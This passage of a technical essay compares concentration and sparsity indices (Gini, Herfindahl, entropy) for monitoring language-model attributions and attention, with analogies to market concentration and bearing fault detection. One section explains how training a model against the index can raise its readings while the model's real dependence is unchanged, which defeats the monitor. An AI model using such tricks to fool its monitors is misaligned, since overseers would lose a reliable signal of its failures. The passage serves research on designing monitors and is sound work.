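The way researchers remove an input can also bias the result. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier that becomes more likely to predict "healthy" when parts of the input are missing, even if the evidence of disease is still visible. Removing one input at a time can also miss reliance altogether. If a model approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, an applicant with both is still approved when either one is removed on its own, so each appears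 to have no effect. Testing all four combinations of the two features gives each an influence of 0.5.

Testing every combination takes many model runs. HullProbe tests 64 combinations with each of six donor ships, for a total of 384 runs per image. With eight parts, roughly the practical limit, it would need 1,536. For text, the usual compromise is to remove one token at a time, which takes 500 extra runs for a 500-token prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) aims to avoid these extra runs by using attention, but notes that earlier attention-based methods were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

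*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the effect of removing each token, to within an error of about ε. The number of runs it needs is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε and does not grow with the length of the prompt. The method assumes that the model is stable, which roughly means that interactions among many tokens are weak. The paper also proves that no method of this kind can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor.

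Without that constant, the formula gives about 215 runs for an error of 0.01 and 2,600 for an error of 0.001. So for a 1,000-token prompt, the method saves runs only at the 0.01 error, and each run takes more computation than usual. An error of 0.01 per token could also add up to 10 over the whole prompt, so the shares would mostly reflect error when the real effects are small.

A monitor can save computation by testing only a sample of prompts. For a million prompts of 500 tokens each, removing every token in turn would take 500 million extra runs. Testing one prompt in a thousand would take 500,000 extra runs, half as many as answering the million prompts. But if a shortcut affects only one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it.

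## Do the axioms pick out the better detector?

Removing inputs one at a time takes too much computation to do for every prompt, so most monitors will keep using an index of attributions or attention weights. The axioms narrow the choice of index, but they don't show that an index satisfying more of them will detect more failures. Economists have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s.

### An index needs a link to an outcome

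*The Measurement of Concentrated Industrial Structure and the Size Distribution of Firms* (Hause, 1977) calls a concentration index "theoretically reasonable" only if a plausible theory links its formula to the outcome it is meant to explain. For Hause, that outcome was the price-cost margin, the share of the price left after subtracting the cost of making one more unit.

In the Cournot model of competition, each firm chooses its output on the assumption that its rivals won't change theirs. Firm i then makes the most profit when:

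(p − c_i)/p = s_i/η

Here p is the price, c_i is the firm's cost of making one more unit, s_i is its market share, and η is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. Weighting each firm's margin by its market share gives the industry average:

Σ s_i × (s_i/η) = Herfindahl/η

If η is 2, a Herfindahl index of 0.20 means an average margin of 10%, and an index of 0.40 means 20%. The formula squares the shares because a larger firm has a higher margin and also counts for more in the average. No comparable theory links attention to wrong answers. Ostmeier and colleagues come closest, with an argument based on how training changes attention, but their measure barely worked on Llama-3.1-8B.

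Hause used the model to decide which axioms to keep, and kept the one that a merger should raise the index. Because a few firms may collude, Hause rejected Hall and Tideman's rule that splitting every firm into k equal parts must divide the index by k. One of Hause's own indices falls only from 0.83 to 0.60, rather than halving, when a market has four equal firms instead of two.

Hause also requires that, as the number of tiny firms facing one large firm grows, the index should approach the square of the large firm's share, not zero. The Herfindahl index meets this requirement, but entropy doesn't. For the attention head that gives half its attention to one token and spreads the rest evenly, if the number of other tokens grows from 999 to 99,999, the effective number stays at 4 by the Herfindahl index but rises from 63 to 632 by entropy.

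The choice of index matters most in concentrated markets. Earlier research found a correlation of 0.94 between the Herfindahl index and the combined share of the four largest firms across 91 US industries. Hause found a correlation of only 0.61 among the 22 most concentrated industries in a Swedish sample.

Kwoka (1985), in *The Herfindahl Index in Theory and Practice*, went further, arguing that nobody can choose among concentration measures by their "intrinsic properties" alone. Kwoka dismissed the literature on axioms, including Hause's paper, and adopted two tests from the economist George Stigler: a measure should follow from a theory of competition, or it should correlate well with observed competitive behaviour. Kwoka concluded that neither test gave grounds for preferring the Herfindahl index, which the US Justice Department had adopted in 1982 for judging mergers.

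Later work gives the index more support. *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity* (Kvålseth, 2022) cites a paper by Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston, who found theoretical and empirical reasons to judge mergers by the change in the Herfindahl index and ignore its level.

### What axioms can still rule out

An index that correlated with past failures may still move for irrelevant reasons in the future. For example, the total size of the attributions might predict defaults well in a lender's historical data, but it would set off an alarm for every applicant once the lender started expressing the model's output in points. Requiring scale invariance would have ruled out that measure before anyone collected data.

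Failures are often rare, so a test may include only a few dozen of them, from a narrow range of conditions. A measure that satisfies an axiom does so for every possible list, including those the test didn't cover. This is useful only if the engineer has correctly identified which changes are irrelevant. For example, a measure that stays the same when zeros are added to the list is helpful when a chatbot ignores irrelevant pages added to a manual, but harmful when ignoring the added pages is the failure.

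### Tests on failing bearings

Mechanical engineers have compared many of the same indices on real machine faults. When a bearing cracks, each ball that rolls over the crack causes a short knock. These knocks concentrate much of the energy in a vibration sensor's signal into a few moments, so a sparsity measure can reveal the damage.

*Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies Hurley and Rickard's six criteria to two measures that engineers had recently adopted. One is negative entropy, the average of (x/x̄) log(x/x̄), where x is the energy at one moment and x̄ is the mean. This is the Theil index under another name. The other is the smoothness index, the geometric mean divided by the ordinary mean, which equals one minus the Atkinson index at ε = 1.

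Cao and colleagues proved that negative entropy satisfies the Robin Hood, scaling, rising tide, cloning and babies criteria. It also satisfies the Bill Gates criterion, although their appendix concludes that it doesn't, and their text and table disagree on the point. By their own formula for a list of two numbers, the index rises once the growing number is larger than the other, which is all the criterion requires.

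They mark the smoothness index as failing four criteria, partly because it falls as a signal becomes sparser. With its sign reversed, as in their plots, it passes the Robin Hood, rising tide and Bill Gates criteria when all the values are positive. It still fails the babies criterion, because a single zero takes the index to its limit and adding another doesn't change it.

They then calculated kurtosis, the smoothness index, negative entropy and the Gini coefficient for bearings that ran until they failed. In the first dataset, with 984 recordings, all four gave some indication of the damage, but they fluctuated widely and did not rise steadily as the bearing deteriorated. In the second dataset, the measures showed only roughly when the damage began. Negative entropy and the Gini coefficient satisfy all six criteria, so meeting the criteria didn't guarantee a steady reading.

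Cao and colleagues designed four new indices from ratios of different kinds of average, most of which give extra weight to small values. These indices rose more steadily and, with an alarm threshold three standard deviations from the healthy average, detected the first fault at recording 533. The researchers first add a constant of 0.065 to the signal. If that constant is in the signal's own units, the new indices aren't scale-invariant. The paper compares the measures mainly through plots and reports no false-alarm rates.

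### Equal axioms, different readings

A simple calculation shows how indices that satisfy the same axioms can disagree about damage. Suppose a signal has 1,000 samples with a background energy of 1, and each sample that contains a knock has an energy of 10. The last row has no knocks, only one stray spike with an energy of 100, such as electrical interference might cause:

| Signal | Kurtosis | Gini coefficient | Hoyer measure | Negative entropy |
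|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knocks | 98 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 100 knocks | 8.1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 300 knocks | 1.8 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| One stray spike | 998 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

Kurtosis falls as the knocks become more frequent and is highest for the stray spike. *Non-negative tensor factorization-based dependence map analysis for local damage detection* (2025) describes both weaknesses. The Hoyer measure is also higher for the spike than for any of the damaged signals. The Gini coefficient is about the same for the spike as for ten knocks, and it rises across all three levels of damage.

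When the number of samples is fixed, the Gini coefficient, the Hoyer measure and negative entropy all meet Hurley and Rickard's criteria. The criteria therefore give a reason to reject kurtosis, but not to choose among the other three.

*Research on sparsity indexes for fault diagnosis of rotating machinery* (2020) responded to this problem by adding three criteria specific to the task. A good index should not depend on the length of the recording, should resist random spikes, and should distinguish fault knocks from the background. The paper used these criteria to compare the Gini coefficient, the Hoyer measure, kurtosis and a ratio of two norms.

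Later indices do better on these practical criteria but are not guaranteed to satisfy all the general axioms. In *Investigations on improved Gini indices for bearing fault feature characterization*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that traditional measures struggled to resist random spikes and distinguish fault knocks at the same time. Their modified Gini indices did both with suitable settings, but they proved only that these indices satisfy at least five of the six axioms. *A full generalization of the Gini index for bearing condition monitoring* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more general family of indices that are guaranteed to satisfy only four. With suitable settings, these indices tracked the health of bearings more accurately than traditional measures.

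Computing time also matters. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) chose the Hoyer measure for detecting anomalies in a stream of images because the Gini coefficient was relatively slow to calculate. The Hoyer measure fails the cloning axiom, but the paper considers this failure mild when there are many pixels. For example, appending a copy of a list of 1,000 values with an effective number of 50 to itself lowers the Hoyer measure only from 0.80 to 0.79.

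In *A systematic framework for the identification and statistical quantification of impulsivity* (August 2026), Grzesiek, Witulska and colleagues set out a way to choose a measure for each machine. They calculate about twenty measures on the same healthy and disturbed signals and rank the measures by a statistic equivalent to the AUROC. To set an alarm threshold, they repeatedly draw pairs of samples from healthy data and record how much the measure differs within each pair. They conclude that no single measure fully captures spikes in a signal, and that the best choice depends partly on the background. The gas compressor they studied, for example, produces spikes even when working normally.

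### How far this carries over to models

An engineer can't use the results for bearings to choose an index for a language model. Physics explains why a cracked bearing produces knocks, so engineers know which direction of change to look for, but a language model's wrong answers can come with either concentrated or scattered attention. A bearing also wears out over many recordings, while a model can give one wrong answer between two right ones.

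Another difference is that every recording in the first bearing dataset has the same length, 20,480 samples, so the cloning and babies axioms don't affect comparisons between recordings. These axioms matter much more when one prompt has 100 tokens and the next has 10,000.

The testing procedure applies to language models better than the ranking of indices does. An engineer can calculate several indices from the same readings, check how each responds to a harmless spike, and set the threshold using readings from the same system's normal operation. In a language model, the closest counterpart to such a spike is an attention sink.

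The bearing results are most relevant to gradual changes, such as a slow shift in the documents a chatbot receives. In such cases, as with a worn bearing, an engineer can compare today's readings with those from a long healthy period.

### When the size of a change matters

An alarm that goes off when the reading rises by 0.05, or a report that concentration has doubled, depends on the distances between readings as well as their order. Kvålseth argues that most concentration indices don't measure these distances properly, and proposes a requirement called value validity.

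The requirement uses a simple mixture. Let each of n features receive an equal part of 1 − λ, and give one feature an extra λ. The list is completely equal at λ = 0 and completely concentrated at λ = 1. An index C has value validity if it changes along a straight line between the two:

C(λ) = (1 − λ) C(0) + λ C(1)

With five features, the Gini coefficient is 0.8λ, so it passes. The Herfindahl index is 0.2 + 0.8λ², so it fails. At λ = 0.5, it is 0.40, but the midpoint between its extremes is 0.60. The top-one share also passes, and so does Kvålseth's own index, which divides each share by its rank from the largest and adds the results. For the credit applicant, this gives 0.50 + 0.20/2 + 0.15/3 + 0.10/4 + 0.05/5 = 0.685.

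If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the largest share rises from 0.36 to 0.52 and the indices change as follows:

| Index | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.16 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.232 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Theil index | 0.069 | 0.252 | 266% |
| Top-one share | 0.36 | 0.52 | 44% |
| Kvålseth's index | 0.565 | 0.674 | 19% |

A claim that concentration has doubled therefore needs both value validity and an index that is zero when the shares are equal, as the Gini coefficient is.

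An alarm set to go off when the Herfindahl index rises by 0.05 would share the index's uneven sensitivity. Starting from five equal shares, λ would have to increase by 0.25 to trigger it, but starting from λ = 0.8, an increase of 0.04 would be enough. It would therefore be slow to detect a new dominant feature in a model with evenly spread reliance, though small changes would set it off in a concentrated one.

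Value validity doesn't settle which index to use, because it tests only lists with one large share and equal smaller ones. Kvålseth's index and the Gini coefficient both have value validity, but they rank the earlier models A (0.64, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12) and B (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) differently. Kvålseth's index ranks A as more concentrated, with 0.77 against 0.70 for B, whereas the Gini coefficient ranks B slightly higher.

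Differences in an index can also take their meaning from its relation to an outcome. In the Cournot model, each rise of 0.1 in the Herfindahl index adds the same amount to the average margin, wherever it starts. An engineer could similarly convert a monitor's readings into observed error rates. If the engineer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of normal readings, replacing the index with its square or logarithm produces the same alarms. Value validity matters for fixed steps and for comparing the sizes of changes, but not for a percentile threshold on a single reading.

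### Training a model on the index

An index can lose its value as evidence if developers train the model to score well on it. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), Erion, Janizek and colleagues added the Gini coefficient of a model's attributions to its training objective, so training rewarded the model both for predicting accurately and for concentrating its attributions on a few features.

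They tested this on medical records from 13,000 patients, with 35 features such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The networks predicted whether each patient would survive for ten years. To see whether sparsity helps when data are scarce, they trained on only 100 patients, tuned on another 100 and tested on the rest, and repeated this 200 times with different samples. They computed attributions with expected gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs.

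The networks trained with the Gini reward predicted survival more accurately than networks trained with the other penalties, and their attributions were more concentrated. The better predictions are evidence that the training changed more than the attributions. But the researchers measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient of the attributions, which the training had rewarded. An independent test would be to remove the features with low attributions and check whether the predictions stayed the same.

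When Erion and colleagues applied the Gini reward to plain gradients instead, sparsity rose, but the predictions were no better than with two standard penalties on the network's weights. They note that methods based only on gradients often fail to change a model's "underlying decision-making".

The credit model shows how this can happen. Suppose a score equals income, measured in suitable units, plus b, where b is 1 for one branch and 0 for the other. Both gradients are 1, so the Gini coefficient is 0. Now suppose training replaces b with a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−20(b − 0.5))). The curve is almost exactly 0 at b = 0 and 1 at b = 1, so every applicant gets practically the same score as before. But the curve is nearly flat at both points, with a gradient of 0.0009. The Gini coefficient therefore rises to 0.499, almost the maximum for two features, even though switching the branch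 still changes the score by almost exactly 1.

Integrated Gradients would detect the branch in this example if the reference applicant came from the other branch, because it adds up the gradient along the whole path between the two applicants. But in the ship experiment with coloured hulls, its attribution to the hull hardly changed when the classifier's real dependence on the colour fell by more than two-thirds.

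Rewarding concentration can also lead a model to drop one of two overlapping features, as Lasso does. This raises the index even though the model still uses the same information. Researchers can also raise the index without any training by trying many attribution methods and keeping the one with the highest Gini coefficient. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding groups of image features that act together, reports the Gini coefficient but evaluates faithfulness separately. A monitor should do the same, and keep at least one test of measured effects out of the training objective.

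### Matching the index to the failure

Each kind of failure calls for a different property:

| Failure | Property needed | Indices that have it |
|---|---|---|
| One cue dominates | Strong response to the largest share, and indifference to added zeros | Top-one share, Herfindahl index |
| The model ignores evidence it used before | Strong response to small shares, and a finite value when some are zero | Entropy, or Hannah-Kay numbers with α between 0 and 1 |
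| An attention sink hides a change among the other tokens | Exact split into groups | Theil index, or entropy by the chain rule |
| Readings drift because longer contexts add ignored tokens | Indifference to added zeros | Entropy, Herfindahl index, effective number |
| Readings drift because attention spreads in proportion to length | Replication invariance | Gini coefficient, Theil index |

The table is derived from the formulas, so it shows which index should respond most to each change, not which changes lead to wrong answers. If the ignored evidence can be identified, such as the applicant's debts, tracking its share of the model's reliance is more direct than using any index. For the last two rows, even the right index needs to be paired with an accuracy check at each length.

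### A fair comparison

A fair test would start by saving the attention weights for one set of answers and calculating every index from them. The indices could be the Gini coefficient, the Theil index, entropy, the Herfindahl index, the Hoyer measure, kurtosis and the top-one share. Each would use the same tokens, heads and averaging method, so that only the formula differed.

The researchers would then control for length in two stages. In the first, they would pair each wrong answer with a right one that has the same prompt and answer lengths. Entropy and the Theil index must give identical results here once their signs are aligned, so any difference would mean there is a bug in the software. In the second stage, they would let the lengths vary naturally and add a detector that uses only length. An index that does well in the second stage but not the first is probably detecting long answers,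 which the MAGIC results did not rule out.

The failures should include ordinary wrong answers and some that the researchers cause deliberately. They could plant a misleading sentence in a document, or ask questions that need two passages and select the cases where removing one passage leaves the answer unchanged. They would choose the heads and settings using some kinds of failure and test on the others, because seven indices and 1,024 heads give 7,168 possible detectors. Even if all were worthless and independent, the best would reach an AUROC of about 0.65 by luck on 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

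They should also fix the direction of each index before the final test. Grzesiek and colleagues score a measure by its AUROC or one minus its AUROC, whichever is higher. That is reasonable for choosing a measure on one machine, but it would hide a change of direction between failures. The version of ML-LOO that scored 0.15 on one attack and 0.74 on another would average 0.80 under this rule, but 0.45 with a fixed direction.

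Finally, the researchers would compare the indices at the same false-alarm rate. For each index, they would set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of right answers, then count the failures it catches. With 1,000 right answers, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%, so they would need 10,000 to narrow that range to about 0.8% to 1.2%. They should then check the rate on new right answers, separately for short and long prompts, because an index could flag 1% overall but almost none of the short prompts and 5% of the long ones.
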